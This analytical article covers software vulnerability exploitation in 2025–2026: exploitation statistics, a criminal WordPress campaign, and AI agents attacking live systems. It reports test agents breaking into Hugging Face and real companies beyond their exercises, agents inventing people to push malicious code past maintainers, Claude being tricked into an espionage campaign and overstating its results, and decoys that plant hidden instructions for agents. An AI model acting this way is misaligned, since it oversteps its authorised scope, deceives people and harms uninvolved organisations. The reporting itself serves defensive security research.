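According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. The table shows how both could fall, with the 2025 counts halved so that both columns cover six months.

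| First known attack | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 40 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 114 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 160 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The share of flaws attacked by the end of the first month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell because more of the flaws attacked later were less than a year old. That could happen even if attackers worked no faster. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, so young flaws now make up a larger share of those available to attackers.

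The second row is better evidence of speed, because attackers began using flaws published in the previous month almost twice as often as in 2025. But perhaps some of these cases would previously have been counted in the first row. If a developer publishes a CVE two days earlier than it used to, an attack that would have come before publication can come after it.

VulnCheck also grouped flaws by publication date. Attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in its figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws grew rapidly, but the number attacked early stayed almost the same. If a shortage of published flaws had been holding attackers back, the extra ones should have led to more attacks. The 2026 figure may still rise as more evidence surfaces.

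Attackers concentrated on content management systems, the programs that run websites, such as WordPress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) lists 163 flaws in that category, 68 in devices at the edge of company networks, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software. Many of the 163 were in WordPress plugins, small add-ons by outside developers. The number of recorded plugin flaws began growing quickly in 2024, when companies such as Patchstack started assigning CVEs to them in bulk, so part of that growth reflects better records.

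### Google's smaller count

Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the year's flaws.

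Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, with 22 in August alone. The other seven months averaged about 9, so August accounts for most of the increase. N-days, which make up the rest of the count, rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and published demonstrations, but attackers also had twice as many disclosures to study by August as in January.

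VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, or about 82 a month, more than four times Google's 18. The two organisations differ mainly in which attacks they count, since they agree fairly well on how many flaws developers and researchers disclosed. VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4 exploited flaws per hundred new CVEs implies about 35,000 CVEs in six months, and Google's one in 431 implies about 61,000 in eight.

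The two counts differ partly because they treat older flaws differently. VulnCheck counts a flaw from 2019 if the first evidence of an attack appears in 2026, while Google's 0.23% covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. Without flaws more than a year old, VulnCheck would still count about 58 a month. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from VulnCheck's many sources, especially those that monitor WordPress plugins. Google's low total suggests that it leaves out many such cases, but neither organisation has published a comparison of the two lists.

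Google Threat Intelligence Group and VulnCheck also define early attacks differently. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone exploited it before a patch was public. VulnCheck uses the CVE's publication date, which can come after the patch. If the maker of the bookshop's software releases a fix on Monday, attackers exploit the flaw on Tuesday and the CVE is published on Wednesday, VulnCheck counts the flaw as exploited before publication, while Google counts it as an n-day because the patch was already public.

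Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Google thinks the difference between the groups largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents. A team that searches login systems and infrastructure will find more serious flaws than one that searches everything.

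### Are AI-found flaws overhyped?

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity combined his own list of flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic with a list from researchers at Berkeley. The combined list has 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had used 14 (1.3%). The 14 include flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and server programs such as Apache ActiveMQ. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", although he calls its impact "real but modest".

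He notes that 1.3% is close to the overall rate of 1.4%, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The overall rate divides all flaws first attacked in those six months, including old ones, by the number of new CVEs. All but 347 of the table's flaws were more than a year old, so by the end of June attackers had used at most 347, or about 1.0%, of the roughly 35,000 CVEs from the first half of 2026. If most AI-found flaws also date from 2026, attackers may have used them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the difference could easily be chance.

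A low exploitation rate could also mean that AI search is helping defenders. A dangerous flaw that a developer fixes before any attacker knows about it will never appear in a catalogue of attacks. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Google staff found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update.

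That explanation fits open-source software less well. Garrity (2026) counted only 27 patches by 21 July for the 1,611 findings in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's dashboard had earlier shown 421 fixes, but even that would be only about a quarter of 1,611. Most of these flaws probably escaped attack because their details were still secret.

Attackers also need only a few good flaws, and the number they use can rise even as the share they use falls. If AI increased the number of published flaws tenfold and the share that attackers use fell by half, attackers would be using five times as many flaws as before. The share also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one flaw might give access to a single server and another to thousands.

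A further problem is that VulnCheck's period ended soon after several AI bug-finding programmes began. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak programme in May. A flaw published in June could be attacked for at most a month before VulnCheck's period ended, yet 61% of the flaws in the table were first attacked more than a month after publication. The delay can be much longer. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its catalogue in 2025, fewer than half had identifiers from that year. The attacks on PHP2Shell came too late to be included in either VulnCheck's or Google's figures.

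Hacktron's AI agent discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, which staff use to control other people's machines. The flaw let attackers run commands without logging in. Help Net Security reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days of public disclosure and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed programs for remote control and for mining cryptocurrency. An organisation that took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports, would have stayed exposed for more than five weeks after the first attack. There is no public sign that the attackers used AI, and they didn't need it to find the flaw because they could read the disclosure.

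The lists of AI discoveries are also incomplete. CVE records have no standard label for AI, and cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Attackers have no reason to say how they found a flaw. In May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day in a popular web-based administration tool. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit.

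Google based that judgement partly on the style of the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google worked with the tool's maker to get the flaw fixed. Google has since reported that both criminals and state groups use teams of AI agents in intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

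Garrity's figures are therefore good evidence that AI-assisted discovery had not caused a surge in attacks by mid-2026. They are a poor guide to how much harm AI-found flaws will eventually do, and they hardly measure the flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

### The files of a criminal crew

Catalogues rarely show how often an attack fails. In June 2026, a criminal group accidentally revealed how often its attacks failed by leaving one of its servers open to the internet for 22 days. SOCRadar's *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) describes about 800 megabytes of tools, target lists and results from that server. SOCRadar, which sells security monitoring, calls the operation WP-SHELLSTORM. The group broke into websites, left a *webshell* on each (a small program that lets the attacker run commands there later) and packaged the access for sale.

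The crew used 27 publicly known flaws, most of them in WordPress plugins, and no zero-days. It found its targets through FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems. *Three weeks with the door open* (Bassill, 2026) gives the exact results for some of the flaws.

| Software with the flaw | Sites tried | Sites with a webshell, by the crew's count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze, a caching plugin for WordPress | 45,057 | 17,064 | 38% |
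| ThemeREX Addons for WordPress | 46,648 | 3,378 | 7% |
| JCE, a text editor for Joomla | more than 560,000 | 77 | 0.014% |

The Breeze attack succeeded about 2,750 times as often as the JCE attack, a difference that the flaws' severity scores don't reflect. The Breeze flaw has a score of 9.8, and so does the JCE flaw under version 3.1 of the scoring system. Under version 4.0, the JCE flaw gets the maximum of 10, according to Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre.

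For these flaws, p₁, p₂ and p₃ were all 1, since each flaw was public and the crew had a program to attack it. The success rate is therefore p₄ × p₅ × p₆, the chance that a listed site was vulnerable, the exploit worked there and nothing blocked it. For Breeze this product is 0.38, so each of the three factors must have been at least 0.38, which means at least 38% of the listed sites were vulnerable.

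More than 400,000 sites use the Breeze plugin, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Breeze Cache Plugin Puts Over 400,000 Websites at Risk* (2026), so the crew claimed about 4% of them. That share is surprisingly high, because the flaw works only if the owner has switched on a feature that stores visitors' profile pictures on the site's own server. The feature is off by default, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that most sites with Breeze were never exposed. The crew probably had a list that favoured vulnerable sites. Bassill describes the crew using FOFA to select sites by plugin and version, but that alone wouldn't reveal whether the feature was on.

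The crew may also have overcounted. SOCRadar confirmed only about 5,700 active webshells for all the flaws together, although site owners could have removed many before it checked. The research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel examined the same files and found evidence that 25,195 different sites had been compromised, which would be unlikely if most of the crew's 17,064 were false. Even if only 5,700 Breeze sites had been compromised, the success rate would be 13%, still about 900 times the rate for JCE.

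SOCRadar attributes the differences to how thoroughly the owners of each kind of site had patched. Bassill also calls the JCE flaw old and mostly patched, but the dates contradict this. JCE's developers released the fix on 3 June, according to Halting Problems, and SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-48907* (2026) dates the CVE to 5 June. The crew noticed that its server had been exposed and deleted part of its logs in early July, so it must have tried the flaw within about a month of the fix. The Breeze flaw had been public since April, so Joomla site owners had less time to patch than Breeze site owners. For patching alone to explain the result, more than 99.9% of half a million Joomla sites would have had to update within weeks.

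A poorly chosen target list is a more likely cause. JCE is an optional Joomla extension, and the crew's largest file listed 587,034 Joomla targets. Many of them may never have had JCE installed, which would make p₄ low whether or not their owners applied patches.

The exploit may also have been unreliable. If it had worked on 38% of vulnerable sites, the lowest rate consistent with the Breeze results for that exploit, only about 200 of the 560,000 sites could have been vulnerable, which would be very few for a well-known Joomla extension. SOCRadar counted 49 public collections of code presented as demonstrating the flaw, but such code often fails. VulnCheck found that AI-generated demonstrations, some of them useless or misleading, accounted for much of the growth in published exploits in 2025. For an attacker who copies a broken demonstration, p₅ is close to zero.

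The crew may instead have attacked only some of the 560,000 sites. Ctrl-Alt-Intel counted about 442,000 distinct combinations of flaw and site in the logs of 18 scanning runs, fewer than the number of Joomla sites alone. Either those logs leave out part of the campaign or the crew checked some sites without attacking them. Even if it attacked only a tenth of the 560,000, its success rate would be 0.14%.

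The files don't show how much each of these factors contributed. None of them involves finding flaws, so an AI system that found more flaws would not have helped the crew with the Joomla sites, though one that checked which sites ran JCE or repaired a faulty exploit might have. Bassill reports that an AI assistant had plainly written some of the comments in the crew's scripts, which suggests that the crew already used AI to write its tools.

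The crew used 27 known flaws and a list of more than 1.4 million domains to break into about 25,000 sites. That was only 1.8% of the list, but it was enough to run a business. The three flaws in the table account for roughly four fifths of the break-ins, so most of the other 24 added little.

The same crew had run a much smaller operation in early May. It used a flaw from 2021 in Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software, to copy 613 configuration files from 11 systems at nine organisations. The files contained database passwords, keys to cloud accounts and private keys for the payment service Alipay. SOCRadar thinks these 11 break-ins funded the campaign against more than a million websites.

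## AI agents on live systems

The WP-SHELLSTORM crew chose its targets itself and, as far as its files show, used AI mainly to write tools. In a few public cases, an AI agent did most of the work, from looking for a weakness to breaking in. One was an authorised trial, and several were accidents in which agents under test reached computers that their testers never meant them to touch.

### A trial on a university network

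Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten security professionals and several AI agents try to break into the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines, most of them running Linux or similar systems, and each participant started with an ordinary student account. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict patching rules, so this network was probably better maintained than the online bookshop's server.

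The team also built its own harness, ARTEMIS. A supervising agent assigns tasks to helper agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work. The table covers the first ten hours, and its numbers of valid and false findings come from the published percentages.

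| | Findings | Valid | False | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 | about $60 each |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | $18 |
| Three runs with older harnesses | 19 | 12 | 7 | — |

About a third of the agents' findings were false, compared with 3% of the professionals'. The mixed version of ARTEMIS still came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewards difficult and severe findings. It would have come third by number of valid findings, because two professionals had 13 each.

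The paper's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which got nearly half its findings wrong. The mixed version, which came second, cost about as much per hour as a professional. If each professional worked ten hours at $60, a valid finding cost about $87 from a person, $66 from the mixed version and $30 from the GPT-5 version. A researcher also watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them. Paying that researcher $60 an hour would raise the cost of a valid finding to about $130 for both versions, though a criminal could do without the supervision.

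The harness made much more difference on the live network than on puzzles. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 49% of the tasks with the ARTEMIS harness and 46% with an older one, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, it scored 53 with ARTEMIS and 19 with the older harness. Agents running on the older harnesses lost track of the overall task and declared it finished early, in one case after less than 20 minutes. Two other systems refused the task, although the same models did it with ARTEMIS.

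Agents did worse than people at tasks that required looking at a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a remote-control page that gave them command of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reached the same page but reported only minor faults in its settings and moved on. It also reported successful logins with default passwords when in fact the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen at once. Working without a screen helped ARTEMIS on another machine, an old server whose administration page would not load in the professionals' browsers because its encryption was out of date. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool that ignored the problem.

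The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It had the skill to exploit them but hadn't noticed them. An agent that moves on after reporting its first finding will keep missing other weaknesses nearby.

Most of the weaknesses that people and agents used were ordinary, such as default and weak passwords, outdated server management software, a mail server that let anyone send messages in the university's name, and an *SQL injection* flaw in one of the university's own web applications, which let text typed into a form reach the database as part of a command. The professionals' 69 valid findings covered 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people had found. Because the findings overlapped so little, the network probably had many more vulnerabilities that nobody reported.

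The trial does not measure p₆, the chance that nothing blocks an attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through actions they would normally have stopped. It also used models from 2025, which are far weaker than those used in the incidents that followed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented attack by AI agents so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although early reports assumed they wanted the answers.

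The first weakness was exposed credentials, a common problem. According to OpenAI, on 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Anyone holding them could publish on the site. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files while processing it. Other agents then found a way to make those servers run commands.

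Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two flaws that let the agents run code through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Both were new, at least to the company. Web software has long had flaws of this kind, where a program treats a stranger's data as instructions, but the agents had to find these two on a live service without a public advisory to lead them there.

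The agents got administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after the first command on one machine. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this progress came from credentials they collected, since each machine they entered held keys to others. When one agent found a credential or a method, others could copy it. Forrest's argument for diversity depends on attackers having to repeat work for each new target, but these agents shared nearly all of their work.

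Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into a server but could read only information about that machine, because the server's credentials allowed nothing more. Another agent modified a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a released product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to concern ExploitGym and CyberGym.

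Hugging Face didn't catch the attack soon enough, although failed attempts on a live server should give an attacker away. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts detected the attack by connecting the signals, but apparently only after the agents had administrator access. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

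Safety filters also hindered the defenders, but not the attackers. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the filters blocked the requests because a record of an attack looks much like an attack. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually take days.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, where they relied more on new flaws. They found several in Artifactory, a JFrog program that many organisations use to store and distribute software packages. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a repaired version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The agents also exploited an n-day, a recently published flaw in the version of the Linux kernel that one machine ran. They downloaded a public exploit and adapted it until it worked on that machine. Hacktron later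 measured this kind of adaptation with PHP2Shell, but here nobody had asked the agents to do it.

### Three organisations that had not noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, although they had been told that they had none and that everything they encountered was part of an exercise.

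In the first incident, a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company's systems, and all four took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Since all four succeeded, the systems probably had a weakness that was easy to find.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for Python programs, for the exercise's fictional company to install. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real machines. One belonged to a security company, previously unknown to the model, that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package copied the company's credentials, and the model used them to go further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes that the scanner had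 wrongly treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

The third case involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It read credentials from a debug page, a developer tool that should never be open to the public, and used SQL injection. Its success rate of about 0.011% is close to the WP-SHELLSTORM crew's rate against the Joomla extension JCE, but the two aren't really comparable, because a scan involves much less than a full attack and the model stopped once it had evidence that its victim was real. Like a criminal who will take any victim, the model searched thousands of systems until it found a weak one, rather than targeting this company in particular.

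Anthropic says the models used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints that required no login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. It doesn't say how long each break-in took, but how long the break-ins went unnoticed may matter more. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach at first had detected anything. For those two, p₆ was 1, and an attacker could have stayed in their systems for weeks.

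The case also shows that public records can miss break-ins. Catalogues of exploited flaws would not include these break-ins because there was no CVE to list, and people might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not kept a full transcript of every run.

### Attacks on people during AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents using seven models attacked a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

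None of the four behaviours that AISI considers most significant relied on a flaw in a server. In the most serious one, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer became suspicious and rejected the change. The agent also sent people files and messages to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. One recipient suspected the file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for such code.

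AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was vigilant. The agents had looked for a way in through the people who maintain software. If the maintainer had agreed, every server that installed the next version would have contained a flaw that no search of the old code could have found. In terms of the six steps, such an attacker tries to raise p₁.

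Some runs had faulty instructions, which wrongly suggested that the exercise had no solution within its rules. Agents at Hugging Face had also often been given impossible tasks. An agent with a hard or impossible task and plenty of time seems more likely to look elsewhere, but AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. Ten runs are too few to estimate how common this behaviour is.

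### Spies and criminals

All these agents were under test, and no one had told them to attack the victims, but people have also used agents to attack systems deliberately. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

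The group had convinced the model that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Anthropic estimates that AI then did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions during each attack. The agents looked for flaws in the targets' systems, wrote exploits for them and collected logins that gave access to more systems. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate or tell which kinds of flaw mattered most. It also sells the model and had a reason to present its detection work favourably.

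Anthropic reported that Claude, when used in attacks, often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake when it reported failed logins as successful.

False findings are a bigger problem in an attack on a live system than in a search of source code, because the attacker has no private copy to test them on. GTG-1002 had to either check each claimed login against the real system, where a failed attempt leaves a trace, or have a person review the claims first, which slows the attack. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be shrinking, since the newer agents at Hugging Face failed thousands of times and still got in, but nobody has published their rate of false claims.

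In May 2026, Google disclosed a zero-day exploit that criminals had built with the help of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes the flaw to a contradiction in the logic of an administration tool, whose developer had written in an exception that let certain users skip the second login check. As with the flaw in vinext's cache, the program did not crash, so a fuzzer had nothing to detect, but a model that reads the code can compare the rule with its exception. Google adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

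This flaw was new and in software that many organisations use, so of the criminal cases it comes closest to what people fear from AI. But an attacker needed a valid password to exploit it, and there is no sign that the exploit worked on a victim. Google says that finding the exploit early may have prevented its use, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes in using it probably got in the way. Both may be true. The crew may have failed at p₅ even though AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit.

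State groups seem to put at least as much effort into known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and test demonstration exploits. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Another group, probably linked to China, used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. One of its tools was Strix, the agent that missed the phpIPAM flaw in Zhang's test. Google doesn't report that either target was breached.

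### Decoys for AI agents

An ordinary honeypot records what an attacker does, but not whether the attacker is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, built one to tell them apart and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). The decoy looked like a poorly protected server, and its replies contained hidden instructions that a script would ignore and a person would find odd, but that a language model might follow. The researchers also timed the visitor's answers, since a model replies faster than a person can type.

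Over several months, the decoy recorded more than eight million attack attempts, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. That is about one in a million, so agents were almost absent from routine attack traffic on the internet at that time. The result is already dated for this field, since it came before GTG-1002 and all the incidents of 2026. The decoy would also have missed any agent that ignored its hidden instructions, and any attacker who used AI to write a script and then ran the script without AI. WP-SHELLSTORM's attacks would probably have looked like ordinary scanning.

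In experiments, decoys can disrupt attacks as well as detect them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that sets up fake vulnerable services for an agent to find. When the agent attacks one, the reply contains hidden instructions, for example to keep exploring an endless set of empty folders. This stopped or diverted the agents in more than 95% of trials. The agents ran on models from 2024 and weren't warned about possible traps. Developers have since trained models to resist instructions hidden in the data they read, so the same text would probably work less often now.

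The incidents of 2026 suggest that a simpler kind of deception, planting false credentials, may last longer. Agents evidently find it hard to tell a real system from an imitation. Claude models took real companies for parts of an exercise, and Mythos 5 took automated scanners for scripted actors. A defender can leave false credentials where an agent will look for them and raise an alarm when someone uses one. The alarm works even if the agent suspects the credentials are false, as long as it tries them, and the agents at Hugging Face tried nearly everything they found. No public account of these incidents mentions such a trap, so this remains a guess.

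### Ordinary weaknesses or new flaws

Many security specialists think AI attackers will get in mostly through weak passwords, wrong settings and old flaws, and much less through new flaws. The table sorts the weaknesses in each case. A flaw counts as new if there was no known fix or public report of it, even if its type was familiar.

| Case | Ordinary weaknesses | New flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
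| University trial, people and agents | Weak and default passwords, outdated software, open remote-control page, open mail server | SQL injection in the university's own application | Access to many machines, with permission |
| Hugging Face | Users' credentials left in public | Processing of uploaded datasets | Administrator access in under 13 hours |
| OpenAI's research systems | Published Linux kernel flaw, not yet patched | Several in Artifactory | Administrator access |
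| Anthropic's three organisations | Weak passwords, endpoints without a login, exposed debug page, trust in public packages | SQL injection in one company's application | Access to all three |
| AISI's test runs | Trust of software maintainers and users | None reported | Most serious attempts failed |
| GTG-1002 | Collected logins | Flaws in targets' systems, types not published | A small number of about thirty targets |
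| Criminals' zero-day | A valid password, needed in advance | Logic flaw in a shared administration tool | No known victims |

Ordinary weaknesses appear in all seven rows, which supports the specialists' view, but new flaws appear in at least five, which seems to contradict it. How far they contradict it depends largely on whether SQL injection counts as new. Nobody had reported the SQL injection flaws in the two web applications, but testers have looked for this type of flaw for more than twenty years, and anyone who checks the forms on a neglected website has a fair chance of finding one. If these flaws count as ordinary, new ones remain at Hugging Face, in OpenAI's systems and in the criminals' tool, and perhaps in GTG-1002's campaign.

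Counting how often each weakness appears also doesn't measure how much an attack depended on it. At Hugging Face, the agents used leaked credentials to publish their dataset, but anyone can open a free account there, so an attacker could presumably have uploaded the same file without the credentials. The file would have done nothing without the new flaws in dataset processing, so those flaws were harder to replace, even though the agents relied mostly on credentials afterwards. By contrast, the criminals' zero-day removed only the second check, so it was no use to anyone without a password.

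The cases are also a poor sample because, like other records of attacks, they include only those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. This bias is weaker for the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, because both organisations had transcripts of what their agents did. A new and complicated flaw would have shown up in those transcripts just as a weak password did. But the transcripts show only the methods the agents needed. An agent that gets in with a weak password has no reason to look for a harder way in, so its success doesn't show that it would have failed against a strong password.

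Whether an attacker needs new flaws may also depend on whether it has a fixed target. Anthropic's research model went through thousands of systems and ended up with a weak one, and there is good evidence that ordinary weaknesses are enough for an attacker like that. Repairing them would protect the owner, although the attacker might move on to another system. At Hugging Face and at OpenAI, the agents were trying to get something from one particular network, and in both cases they found new flaws to get further. GTG-1002 also chose its targets, but Anthropic published too little about the flaws to say whether the group needed new ones. The Hugging Face and OpenAI cases show that leading models had found the flaws they needed by July 2026, but two cases can't establish how often an agent with a fixed target will do so.

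## Whether finding and fixing flaws reduces the supply

The people who maintain a program can search it for flaws with the same AI models attackers use, and a flaw is useless to attackers once every server has the fix. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks this will eventually favour defenders. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, he argues that attackers have long benefited from flaws that skilled people could find but machines couldn't. An attacker can spend months of expensive work finding one such flaw, while the defender has to find every one. If AI makes all flaws cheap to find, attackers lose most of that advantage. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Holley as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

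For the supply of usable flaws to shrink in this way, five things have to be true:

1. AI searches find most of the flaws that an attacker could exploit.
2. Defenders find them before attackers do.
3. Developers write fixes.
4. The fixes reach the servers.
5. New code adds fewer flaws than the fixes remove.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose there are 1,000 openings, each one flaw on one server, and use invented rates for illustration. Defenders find 80% of the flaws, reach 90% of those before attackers do, and fix 70% of the ones they reach first. If 60% of servers install each fix, about 300 of the 1,000 openings are closed. Another 200 or so remain open on servers whose owners haven't installed an available fix. Those servers are in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fix.

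### Finding most of them, and first

Holley writes that Mozilla's engineers, who have years of experience with reports from outside researchers, know of no kind of flaw that people can find and Claude Mythos Preview can't. But the first premise depends on how many flaws the model finds, not just which kinds. A model can find one timing error in a browser and still miss twenty others. In May, Mozilla conceded in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". The Vanguard USA quotes Ryan Austin, who found the PHP2Shell flaws, as saying that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

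Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of Mozilla's account who runs the security consultancy flyingpenguin, supplied a little more evidence. He considers the warnings about Mythos Preview to be marketing. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he ran two cheaper Claude models in his own harness and reported eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the vulnerabilities matched findings from Mythos Preview. If the other six are real, either Mythos Preview had missed them or nobody had published them yet.

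Ottenheimer's test matters more for the second premise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations to let defenders search first. But Ottenheimer used models that anyone can buy, and Mozilla itself had found many unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also on general sale. Attackers could have run the same searches. Mozilla's head start therefore came largely from effort. It had built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system and had engineers ready to handle the results.

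Fixing a flaw also leads people to search for more. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on his blog "an army of AI-using researchers" who study each batch of fixes for similar mistakes nearby. The researchers he hears from report the flaws they find, but an attacker can do the same search and keep the results secret.

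### From report to fix

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software gives the best public figures on repair. The table compares the company's totals for May with those on its November dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

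The number of unfixed flaws tripled even though the share that had been fixed doubled. Over this period, Anthropic's total grew by an average of about 21 reports a day, while developers produced about three fixes a day.

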